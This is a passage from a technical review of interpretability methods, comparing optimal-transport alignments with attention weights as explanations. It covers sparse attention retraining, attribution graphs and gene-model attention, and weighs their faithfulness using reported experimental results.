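With ε = 1, the first pass over the rows in the example gives the softmax table divided by 3. Its columns add up to 0.363, 0.394 and 0.243 instead of 0.333 each, so the algorithm continues. The diagonal entries settle at about 0.294, 0.290 and 0.302. All nine entries are still positive and would count as active, since the smallest is about 0.003 and the threshold of 0.01/(n × m) is 0.001. With ε = 0.1, every entry off the diagonal is below 10⁻¹⁰.

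Like softmax, the Sinkhorn algorithm therefore cannot produce an exact zero, and ε acts as a temperature. Swanson and colleagues lowered ε in stages to 10⁻⁴, but the lowest temperature they tried for attention was 0.01. Part of the difference in sparsity may come from this gap in temperature, although attention scores and transport costs are not on the same scale.

Later studies show how much the choice of ε matters. Arase, Bao and Yokoi (2023), in *Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Unbalanced Word Alignment*, set ε to 0.1 with costs between 0 and 1 and got dense tables, which needed a threshold to be readable. *AvAtar* (2026) examined 300-by-300 samples from several transport methods with small ε and found that over 99% of the entries were close to zero, compared with 99.7% zeros in a perfect one-to-one matching of that size.

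### Replica points and dummy points

Ordinary transport can still produce around 60 links between news articles averaging 31 sentences, which Swanson and colleagues considered too many. They reduce the number by adding artificial points to the two documents before solving the transport problem. A replica point copies a real sentence so that the sentence can have more than one partner. A dummy point can be matched to any sentence at zero transport cost, which allows that sentence to have no real partner. They add enough points to make both sides the same size, so that the solution is a one-to-one matching, and then ignore every link to a dummy point.

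In the one-to-k version, every sentence in the shorter document gets k partners. The relaxed version allows each of them up to k partners, and the exact-k version fixes the number of links in the whole table. For documents of 20 and 30 sentences, the constructions look like this:

| Version | Dummies added to the shorter document | Dummies added to the longer document | Links between real sentences |
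|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transport | 0 | 0 | at most 49 |
| One-to-one | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Relaxed one-to-one | 30 | 20 | at most 20 |
| Exact-4 | 26 | 16 | 4 |

In the last row, the 16 dummies on the longer side can take at most 16 of the 20 sentences, so at least four must link to real ones. Every real link has a positive cost, so the cheapest plan makes no more than four. In the three-sentence example, exact-2 transport would keep the two links that cost 1 and drop the one that costs 2. The relaxed version uses negative cosine similarity as its cost, because without some negative costs every sentence would go to a dummy.

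All the links in these constrained plans have the same weight. This makes the table simpler to read, but the weights no longer rank the links, so readers have to look at the costs to find the closest match.

Allowing sentences or words to have no partner makes a large difference when two texts say different things. Arase and colleagues computed transport plans from BERT's word vectors, without further training, and compared them with human word alignments. In one set of sentence pairs, 63.8% of the words had no counterpart. Exact transport, which must match every word, got an F1 score of 20.6 on this set, while partial transport, which can leave words unmatched, got 89.0. Smoothing and thresholding raised these scores to 88.8 and 92.2, respectively. The scores measure agreement with people and don't show how faithfully the alignments explain a model's predictions.

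### Accuracy with few links

Swanson and colleagues tested their model on two ranking tasks. On StackExchange, the model searches for forum posts similar to a given post, and on MultiNews, for news articles about the same events. They set k to 2 for the forum posts and 6 for the news after looking at alignments on validation data.

| Model | StackExchange, active pairs | StackExchange, top result correct | MultiNews, active pairs | MultiNews, top result correct |
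|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 23 | 88.0% | 637 | 96.3% |
| Sparsemax attention | 19 | 88.3% | 330 | 97.1% |
| Ordinary transport | 8 | 86.1% | 48 | 97.2% |
| One-to-one | 4 | 83.9% | 19 | 96.8% |
| Relaxed one-to-one | 3 | 81.8% | 19 | 94.1% |
| Exact-k | 2 | 87.8% | 6 | 96.6% |

On the MultiNews articles, exact-k transport used about a hundredth as many links as softmax attention and ranked a correct article first slightly more often. It was slightly less likely to rank a similar article above a dissimilar one (96.4% against 97.8%). MultiNews may be an easy test, since nearly every model ranked a correct article first over 96% of the time. Articles about the same event share names and places, so a few sentence pairs are probably enough to identify a match.

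On StackExchange, which is harder, the type of constraint mattered more than the number of links. Relaxed one-to-one transport, with three links, scored over six percentage points lower than softmax attention, while exact-2 scored only 0.2 points lower. This may be because a fixed number of links makes the totals easier to compare between posts.

For the e-SNLI sentence pairs, the researchers also checked whether the selected words were sufficient for the prediction. The last column compares the selected words with words that people highlighted.

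| Model | Accuracy with all weights | Accuracy with selected links only | Words selected | Agreement with people (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 82.1% | 76.3% | 37.9% | 32.2 |
| Softmax, temperature 0.1 | 81.5% | 73.9% | 33.0% | 36.5 |
| Sparsemax attention | 75.0% | 63.5% | 12.5% | 17.2 |
| Relaxed one-to-one | – | 82.4% | 69.1% | 34.6 |
| Exact-4 | – | 81.4% | 38.7% | 35.4 |
| Exact-3 | – | 81.3% | 29.6% | 39.8 |
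| Exact-2 | – | 81.3% | 21.6% | 27.8 |

Exact-3 transport was 5 points more accurate than softmax attention with most of its weights removed at test time, and 0.8 points less accurate than softmax attention with all its weights. The second comparison better shows how much accuracy is lost to sparsity, because only the transport models had learned to work with a few links.

The cut also seems to have been harsher than the usual threshold of 0.01/(n × m). In a row that adds up to 1, the largest of m weights is at least 1/m, so the usual threshold would keep every word in at least one of the two sentences. Sparsemax attention kept only 12.5% of all the words, fewer than that threshold would keep. The fall in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of what happens when only negligible weights are removed.

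In MultiRC, a model judges whether an answer to a question is correct, given a passage. With RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, as the encoder, softmax attention scored 62.6 on the task and 21.3 for agreement with sentences that people had highlighted. Exact-3 transport scored 62.0 on the task and 37.3 for agreement. When the researchers trained exact-2 transport on the highlights as well, agreement rose to 51.3 and the task score was 61.0.

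The advantage on MultiRC depended on the encoder. With a recurrent encoder, sparsemax attention scored 25.0 on agreement, higher than three of the five transport models trained without highlights. Swanson and colleagues nevertheless write that their models still outperformed attention.

They also asked eight people to rate 270 explanations of matches between forum posts. The explanations came from exact-2 transport, sparsemax attention and softmax attention with a temperature of 0.01. For the attention models, they showed only the top two or three pairs. Transport got the best overall ratings because its pairs repeated each other less, but the attention models' pairs were more relevant. The lower redundancy is partly due to the one-to-one constraint, which prevents a plan from using the same sentence twice. Attention can pick several versions of one good match, which makes its pairs more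 repetitive but also more likely to be relevant.

Transport adds no trainable parameters to the encoder, but the repeated rescaling takes time. On StackExchange, training took 3.3 times as long as with attention, and comparing two posts took 1.6 times as long.

### Faithfulness in the ranking models

The ranking models' score is the total cost ⟨C, P⟩, so each link contributes its cost times the amount of sand it carries. In the three-sentence example, the links contribute 0.33, 0.33 and 0.67, which add up to 1.33. These contributions make up the whole score, and we don't have to choose between different rules for dividing it among the links.

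Unlike attention weights, the plan's entries are also guaranteed to show how the score responds to small changes in cost. If the cost of the first link rises from 1 to 1.5, the total rises by 0.5 × 1/3 ≈ 0.17, where 1/3 is the link's entry in the plan. This holds until the link's cost reaches 6, when another matching's total becomes lower.

Removing a link is different, because the optimal plan then changes. If the first sentence can no longer link to its partner, the lowest-cost matching has a total cost of 3. This is an increase of 1.67, five times what the link contributed. Sentences without links also matter, because the optimization included their costs and left them unlinked because those costs were too high. The score is therefore linear in the plan only when the costs are fixed, and the plan depends on all the costs together.

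A reader also can't tell from the alignment why a particular cost is low. On the ranking tasks, the models encode each sentence separately, so a link refers only to the two sentences it connects. But the cost is a distance between two neural network vectors, and it doesn't show which words made them similar. *RadOT-Eval* (2026), a method for comparing radiology reports, avoids this difficulty by building each cost from four named parts: differences in the finding, the anatomy, whether the finding is present or absent, and the wording. The weights are fixed in advance, so a reader can see why the method matched two statements.

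### Faithfulness in the classification models

For e-SNLI and MultiRC, the plan works as a mask that selects hidden states for a two-layer network. One link's effect can therefore depend on the others, as in the decomposable attention baseline. With three links, one could test every combination, but Swanson and colleagues did not report doing so.

The e-SNLI models also mix information across words before aligning them, so a link between "sunny" and "thunder" may carry information about both whole sentences. Accuracy stayed between 81.3% and 81.4% whether the model had two, three or four links, which suggests that this happened. If the evidence came from the linked words alone, halving the number of links would probably have lowered accuracy more. An encoder that processes each word separately would provide a clearer test.

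Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, classify two of the transport models as "Not Faithful" because, by their account, the final network receives the encoded first sentence as well as the alignment. But Swanson and colleagues say their models use the alignment as a mask and hide inactive inputs during evaluation. If that description is right, the label is too harsh, at least on this ground.

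In the same study, models scored lower under the stricter condition. Guerreiro and Martins built their own sparse matchings with a different optimisation method and trained some models with access to the first sentence only through the links. On SNLI, a model allowing each word at most one partner had an F1 of 0.85 under this condition and 0.86 without it. With a limit of four links, the scores were 0.82 and 0.85. On MNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts, a limit of six links gave 0.68 and 0.75. Even the stricter models receive the second sentence in full, so their predictions don't depend only on the links.

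Their most telling experiment used HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shared words. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge" contain the same words, but the first doesn't entail the second. A model trained on MNLI got only 0.5% of such non-entailment pairs right, while a model whose training data also included 30,000 HANS-like examples got 99.98% right. Yet the two models produced similar alignments.

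Nearly identical alignments can therefore lead to opposite predictions. The extra training changed how the final network used the selected words, which the alignment doesn't show. Guerreiro and Martins judged the similarity by inspection instead of measuring it, but a change in accuracy from almost 0 to almost 100% would be hard to explain by small differences between the alignments.

### Explaining a model after training

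*Alignment Rationale for Natural Language Inference* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argues that building sparse alignments into a model lowers its accuracy and doesn't help explain models that already exist. Its method, AREC, takes a trained model and searches for a small set of links that preserves the model's output. It uses gradients to minimise a loss with three parts: the change in the model's scores, the number of links kept, and a penalty for scattered links that don't form phrases.

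They applied AREC to the decomposable attention model, a recurrent model called ESIM, and BERT. In most cases, it preserved the original scores better than the other explanation methods they tried. As they acknowledge, the comparison favours AREC because it is partly based on the quantities that AREC optimises. Attention weights also did well. When they kept only the highest-ranked links, ranking by attention preserved the scores better than most of the alternatives did, especially in ESIM.

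This complicates the comparison on e-SNLI. Swanson and colleagues showed that attention models lose accuracy when a threshold removes most of their links, but a search like AREC's might find a few links that preserve the prediction. That would show that those links are sufficient after training, but not that the model relied only on them.

How links are removed also matters. The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) describes tests of alignment explanations for a BERT-based search model, in which replacing text gave more reasonable measures of faithfulness than deleting it.

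### Later uses of transport

Yu, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Partial Transport based Sentence Selection for Long-form Document Matching*, tested the dummy-point method on longer documents. They used a transport plan to pick five sentences from each document and passed them to a separate matching model. On a plagiarism dataset with about 47 sentences per document, BERT's accuracy was 59.6% when it read only the first 510 words and 66.3% when it read sentences chosen by ordinary transport. Accuracy rose to 87.9% with the relaxed version from Swanson and colleagues, and to 89.1% with partial transport using a quarter of the mass.

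Yu and colleagues argue that long documents of unequal length need so many dummies that links to them can overwhelm the real ones. But the 1.2-point gap is small, and they did not try exact-k transport, which controls the number of links much as partial transport controls the amount of mass moved.

They also tested faithfulness on a dataset of scientific citations, using a BERT model that reads documents sentence by sentence. Accuracy was 91.9% with all the sentences, 92.7% with only the selected ones and 77.3% with only the unselected ones. The first two figures match their main results for two separately trained models, so the test shows that the selected sentences are useful for the task, but not that the original model relied on them. The matching model also receives the sentences without the links between them, so the alignment can explain which sentences the model read but not how it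 compared them.

*Explainable Legal Case Matching via Inverse Optimal Transport-based Rationale Extraction* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) learns the costs from alignments that people have labelled. Sentence pairs above a threshold count as reasons for a match and pairs below it as reasons against, so a small entry doesn't mean the model ignored the pair. A language model then writes explanations from these reasons, and a final module predicts the label from both. This puts much more nonlinear processing between the alignment and the prediction than the shallow networks that Swanson and colleagues allowed.

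More recent work often recommends transport for its readable alignments without testing whether they explain a prediction. *Learning Image-Text Matching with Optimal Partial Transport* (2026) shows examples in which each word links to a few meaningful regions of a picture, the same kind of evidence that researchers first offered for attention. *Measuring What is Repeated and Novel in Earnings Disclosures Using Optimal Transport* (2026) uses transport to find what two company disclosures have in common, and keeps a link between two paragraphs only if each is among the other's most likely matches. The alignment is itself the result here, so there is no later network for it to explain.

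## Attention weights in current language models

The transport models produce readable alignments by limiting a small matching network to a few links. A language model has hundreds of attention heads, and most of their outputs pass through many more layers before they affect a prediction, so both of Swanson and colleagues' objections apply more strongly. Few researchers now try to read the tables of attention weights directly. Some change the weights and observe the effect, some retrain the model to use fewer links, and others try to explain why a head attends where it does.

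### Raising attention on function words

Dangal and Shakya tested whether function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation marks) become more useful when they get more attention. They started from the idea that these tokens pass context along a sentence. If the tokens do so through the attention they receive, giving them more should help the model. They therefore added a constant, δ, to the score of every function token in every layer and head, just before softmax. They tried values of δ up to 2 on four models without instruction training and measured degradation, which is how much is lost as the distance between tokens grows.

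| Model | Random seeds | Effect of the extra attention |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Harm of up to 5.03 percentage points |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Gains of up to 2.82 points at short distances, losses of up to 1.53 at longer ones |

They conclude that average attention mostly reflects what a model does without causing it, and that function tokens contribute through the contents of their hidden states. They call the harm to LLaMA-3.2-3B preliminary because the result comes from only two seeds. They checked whether attention had shifted only between tokens five positions apart, where it rose by 16% in OPT and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. At distances of 40 to 90 tokens, attention sinks could have absorbed the extra weight.

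The 16–24% figure is oddly small. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by about 7.4, so if function tokens held 20% of a row's weight, their share should rise to about 65%. The starting values in the check are also close to the paper's averages for all tokens at that distance (0.0113 in both cases for OPT). The check may therefore have included ordinary words, in which case the intervention was much stronger than the 16–24% figure suggests. A change that strong in every head at once would also disturb heads that were doing something else. The experiment is good evidence that more attention on function tokens doesn't help in general, but we can learn little from it about whether a particular head's weights matter.

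Another experiment gave the models four made-up facts separated by filler text and checked whether the right name outranked the three distractors. These are the results when the relevant fact was 80 tokens back:

| Model | Fall in average attention since distance 5 | Right name ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 10.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.7% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 84.0% |

In Dangal and Shakya's figures for three models, the less attention a model lost, the better it did. This is the order that the loss of attention would predict, although they write that OPT's lead over LLaMA is the opposite. The models also differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't show that attention was the cause. A better argument for their conclusion is that OPT's success rate rose from 36% at a distance of 10 tokens to 84% at 80, while its attention fell. Even this is uncertain, because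 the spacing between the facts changed along with the distance.

### Similar attention, different reasons

*Surrogate Fidelity*, a 2026 study from Meta, examines when an open model can be used to explain a closed one. Its main test uses yes/no questions about a short passage. Chlenski and colleagues removed each sentence from a prompt, one at a time, and recorded how the model's preference for one answer over the other changed. They also added up the attention each sentence received in five open models from the Llama and Qwen families.

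The researchers report agreement as r², the share of the variation in one set of numbers accounted for by a straight-line fit to the other. The median r² between two models was 0.90 for average attention but only 0.40 for the effects of removing sentences. Models therefore attend to much the same sentences but depend on different ones. One open model's attention predicted another's removal effects with a median r² of 0.005.

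That last comparison is between models, so it doesn't directly test whether attention explains the model it comes from. But if a model's attention perfectly matched that model's removal effects, it should predict another model's effects with an r² of about 0.40. The observed r² was only 0.005, and rollout and maximum attention did no better.

Part of the failure may occur because attention weights don't show whether an effect is positive or negative. Even a perfect measure of each effect's size could correlate poorly with the signed effects. The choice of sentences also matters. When the researchers predicted the size of removal effects from how far the last hidden state moved, r² rose from 0.108 over all parts of the prompt to 0.425 over passage sentences alone. Attention might also do better on passage sentences alone.

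Removal effects transfer better between models, at least when one sentence clearly supports the answer. In the third of prompts where Qwen 2.5-14B relied most on a single sentence, its removal effects identified GPT-4o's most influential passage sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing by word overlap and 29% for choosing at random. In the remaining prompts, Qwen's removal effects identified that sentence only 47% of the time.

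### Retraining a model to use fewer links

If nearly all the links in a language model are dispensable, the density objection has a direct answer, which is to train the model to do without them. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, which first appeared in December 2025, takes a finished model and continues its training with a gate on every link. A gate is either 1 (open) or 0 (closed), and the head's output becomes

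output at position i = the sum over j of gateᵢⱼ × softmax weightᵢⱼ × value vectorⱼ

The model draws each gate at random, and the probability that it is open is a sigmoid of the product of the query and the key. If the product is 3, the gate opens with a probability of 0.95, and if it is −3, with a probability of 0.05. Training then solves a constrained problem:

minimise the expected number of open gates, subject to prediction loss ≤ target

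A multiplier adjusts during training to enforce the limit on the loss. Training puts more weight on closing gates when the loss is below the target, and more on prediction when the loss rises above it. Researchers don't have to set the number of links per token in advance, which matters because many tokens end up with none in a given head.

The remaining weights aren't rescaled to add up to 1, so a head can be turned off by closing all its gates instead of putting its weight on the first token. In the retrained GPT-2, attention to the first token drops sharply after the first three layers and is close to zero from layer 5 on.

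Draye, Lei and colleagues report that the retrained GPT-2 keeps 0.22% of its links and OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, keeps 0.44%. They allowed the loss to rise slightly, from 3.48 to 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to 2.29 for OLMo, which means the retrained models give the correct next token about 2% and 4% less probability on average. The retrained OLMo's results on standard benchmarks stayed close to the original's.

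The percentages are easier to judge as counts. GPT-2 can read 1,024 tokens but was retrained on texts of only 64. If the 0.22% refers to permitted pairs, about 660 links remain across all 144 heads, down from nearly 300,000. OLMo's texts had 512 tokens, so 0.44% of the permitted pairs is still about 580 links in an average head. On average, each of OLMo's many heads therefore has almost as many links as the 637 sentence pairs that made Swanson and colleagues' attention baseline too dense to read.

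A person therefore still needs to know which links matter for a given prediction. To find out, Draye and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces a component's values with those from a slightly altered prompt and measures how the model's preference for the right answer changes. They ranked the components by this effect and kept the fewest top-ranked ones that preserved 90% of the preference. On a task that required copying the next letter of a repeated string, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the retrained one needed 9. Across all tasks, the retrained models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

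These ratios depend on the ranking, which scores components one at a time. If two heads can stand in for each other, patching only one may have little effect, so both can rank low. The original models' circuits may therefore look larger than they are.

The retrained model also works differently from the original. For two GPT-2 tasks, the most important heads in the two versions overlapped by 40–50%. The links that remained in the sparse version overlapped with the strongest links in the corresponding original heads by only 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues expected this because they wanted to reorganise the computation rather than prune the old one. A circuit from the sparse GPT-2 therefore explains the sparse GPT-2, which is enough for a developer willing to release that version but not for someone auditing a model already in use. *Understanding AI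 from the Inside* lists the need for retraining as the method's main limitation.

The method also avoids part of the problem behind the 2021 doubts about sparse attention, which is that hidden states mix information from different words before the attention step. Attention is the only way for information to move between positions in a transformer, so removing over 99% of the links in every layer limits this mixing, although a few links in succession can still carry a lot of information. Repeating Brunner and colleagues' measurements of mixing on a retrained model would show how large the benefit is.

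Long texts may be less of an obstacle than the short training examples suggest. In a preliminary test, a LLaMA model with one billion parameters and a context of 8,192 tokens kept about 0.4% of its links. It found a sentence hidden in a long text with 0.919 accuracy, against 0.918 for a dense version trained on the same data. Finding one sentence needs few links, though, so this test provides little information about tasks that combine evidence from many places.

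### Where a head looks and what it moves

Researchers can also explain a model's attention without changing the model. Anthropic's attribution graphs, first published in 2025, describe how a language model processes one prompt. Their nodes are features, which are directions in the model's hidden states that an extra network has learned to detect. People can often label these features, for example as "correct answer". An edge shows how much one feature contributes to another.

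The early graphs treated attention weights as fixed numbers. This made the contributions linear and therefore easy to add up, but it left out why a head attended where it did. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph showed that the name came from the earlier "Sally", which explains very little, because the interesting question is why the model attended to that word.

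Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap by analysing separately where a head looks and what it moves. Where it looks depends on the score, a product of the query and the key. If both hidden states are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each side. Suppose that the query position contains "answer needed" with strength 2 and "name" with strength 1, and the key position contains "correct answer" with strength 3 and "number" with strength 1:

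| Pair of features | Strengths multiplied | Head's response to the pair | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| answer needed, correct answer | 6 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| answer needed, number | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| name, correct answer | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| name, number | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The contributions add up to a score of 3.0, and nearly all of it comes from the first pair. In practice, the features never account for the whole hidden state, so the sum also includes error terms.

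For what a head moves, they calculate how much of an edge in the graph passes through it:

head's share of the edge = strength of source feature × strength of target feature × how well the head converts one into the other × attention weight

This resembles the exact contribution in a model with a linear readout. A head can attend strongly to a token and still have a share of zero if it doesn't convert the source feature into the target feature.

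Attention weights can hold a lot of information once someone knows which heads to look at. For example, Haiku says yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and pass on a signal that the statement is plausible. Other heads do so when the two clash, and pass on a signal that something is wrong. The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and then compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

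To test this, the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one, but only in the queries of these heads. The first group attended less to "banana", the second group attended more, and the answer changed from yes to no. So the attention weights carry the result of the comparison. Averaging all the heads could easily hide this, because the link from the colour to "banana" may be equally strong whether the answer is yes or no.

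They also found that heads can compensate for one another. To stop the model from repeating "Sally", they had to intervene on about 3–10% of the heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many, probably because later heads had been compensating. A small effect from removing one head is therefore weak evidence that the head did nothing. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam et al., 2025) similarly reports that a head's role depends on the other heads, and that a language model can contain several small circuits, each sufficient for the same task.

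The method explains scores better than it explains weights. In the worked example, a score of 3.0 gives a weight of 0.12 if the only other position scores 5, and 0.88 if it scores 1. To explain the weight, a reader also has to know why the other positions scored as they did. Kamath and colleagues can calculate this, but they still look for the important competing effects by hand. Their attributions through the feed-forward layers are also no longer linear, so an explanation may hold only for the prompt they studied. In a multiple-choice example, error terms hid how the model had recognised the correct answer.

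Interventions make circuit explanations much more convincing than a labelled plot, but these explanations don't cover the whole model. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to account for.

### Signals that cause attention

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, ask a narrower question and don't need an extra network. When a head attends from one token to another, they look for the smallest set of earlier components, writing in the smallest set of directions, without which the head would not have attended to that token. They get the candidate directions from a standard decomposition of the product of the head's query and key matrices. This decomposition splits every attention score into a sum of separate channels, and usually only a few channels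 matter.

Softmax makes it hard to divide a weight among these channels, so they replace the weight with a linear quantity:

relative attention = the token's score − the average score of the other tokens

Whenever a token receives more than an even share of the weight, its relative attention is positive, but the reverse doesn't hold. For example, if a token has a score of 3 and the other three have 5, −5 and −5, its relative attention is about 4.7, but softmax gives it a weight of only 0.12 because most of the weight goes to the token with a score of 5.

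A follow-up by Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, works with the softmax weight directly. It treats each combination of a component and a channel as a candidate signal, ranks the signals with integrated gradients, and removes them one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. For sentences in which the model has to name the person receiving something, the average circuit shrank from 639 to 154 edges in GPT-2 and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B.

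The researchers then asked a language model to describe each signal in words, and tested whether a judge model could use the description to tell texts with a strong signal from random ones. The descriptions worked better than chance for 63% of the signals in GPT-2, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Beating chance is a low bar, and the judge's median accuracy was 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 respectively, where guessing would give about 0.5. The largest model had the lowest share, which isn't encouraging for much larger ones, although three models from different families are too few to establish a trend.

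The signals also vary with the wording of the prompt. In GPT-2, swapping the order of the two names in the prompt led to a clearly different circuit for the same task. An explanation of the model's attention on one sentence may therefore not hold for another with the same meaning.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) offers another way to find meaningful channels. The method isolates the part of the query-key interaction that appears when two positions share a chosen property, such as a semantic category. This makes the channels easier to label, but researchers have to choose the property in advance.

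All these methods trace the causes of attention, but attention is only one of the causes of a prediction. Franco and colleagues found that removing the signals often impaired the model's performance on the task, so the attention they explain was at least partly responsible for the answers. A complete account of a prediction would also have to follow the head's output through the later layers, where the attribution problem remains.

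### Attention between genes

Biologists have used the attention between two genes in Geneformer and scGPT as evidence that one regulates the other. These transformers are trained on measurements of gene activity in millions of single cells, and they represent a cell roughly as a language model represents a text, with genes as tokens. Biologists can test the inferred relationships by switching a gene off and seeing which others change.

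Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, did so with data from 280 such experiments on a line of leukaemia cells. The scores below are the probability that a gene that changed ranks above one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance:

| Used to predict which genes change | Score |
|---|---|
| Geneformer's attention between the two genes | 0.704 |
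| Ordinary correlation between the two genes | 0.703 |
| How much the second gene's activity varies | 0.881 |
| Three simple properties of the second gene | 0.895 |

The last two rows make attention look less informative. A gene's variability predicts well because some genes react to almost any disturbance, but it is the same whichever gene the experimenters switch off, so it can't reveal a relationship between two particular genes. Adding attention to the three simple properties lowered the score by 0.0004. In retinal cells, attention scored higher than correlation (0.747 against 0.658), but it again added almost nothing to the simple properties, which scored 0.942 on their own.

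Researchers rarely test attention plots for text strictly against simpler explanations. A word could receive a high attention weight because it is rare or stands at a certain position, and a table of links would make that look like a relationship with the word attending to it. Testing the table against such properties first would take little work.

Kendiukhov also removed the heads whose attention best matched a database of known gene regulation. Removing the top 50 of Geneformer's 324 heads had no significant effect on the score, while removing 20 random heads lowered it slightly, from 0.704 to 0.697. Kendiukhov takes this as causal evidence that the "regulatory" heads don't matter. But the starting score of 0.704 comes from attention in layer 13. If the test kept using that layer, changes to later layers could not have affected the score, which would explain why removing every head in layer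 14 left it exactly the same. The best-matching heads tend to be in late layers, so removing random heads would have been more likely to change the score. The comparison with simple gene properties doesn't depend on the removal test and is much stronger evidence.

The attention weights partly match known protein interactions in early layers and known gene regulation in late layers. They didn't improve predictions about the experiments, but this doesn't necessarily mean they fail to reflect the model faithfully. If Geneformer never learned which genes regulate which, even a perfectly faithful account of it wouldn't contain that information. A companion study, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), suggests this may be the case, since it searched the hidden states of both models and found little regulatory logic.
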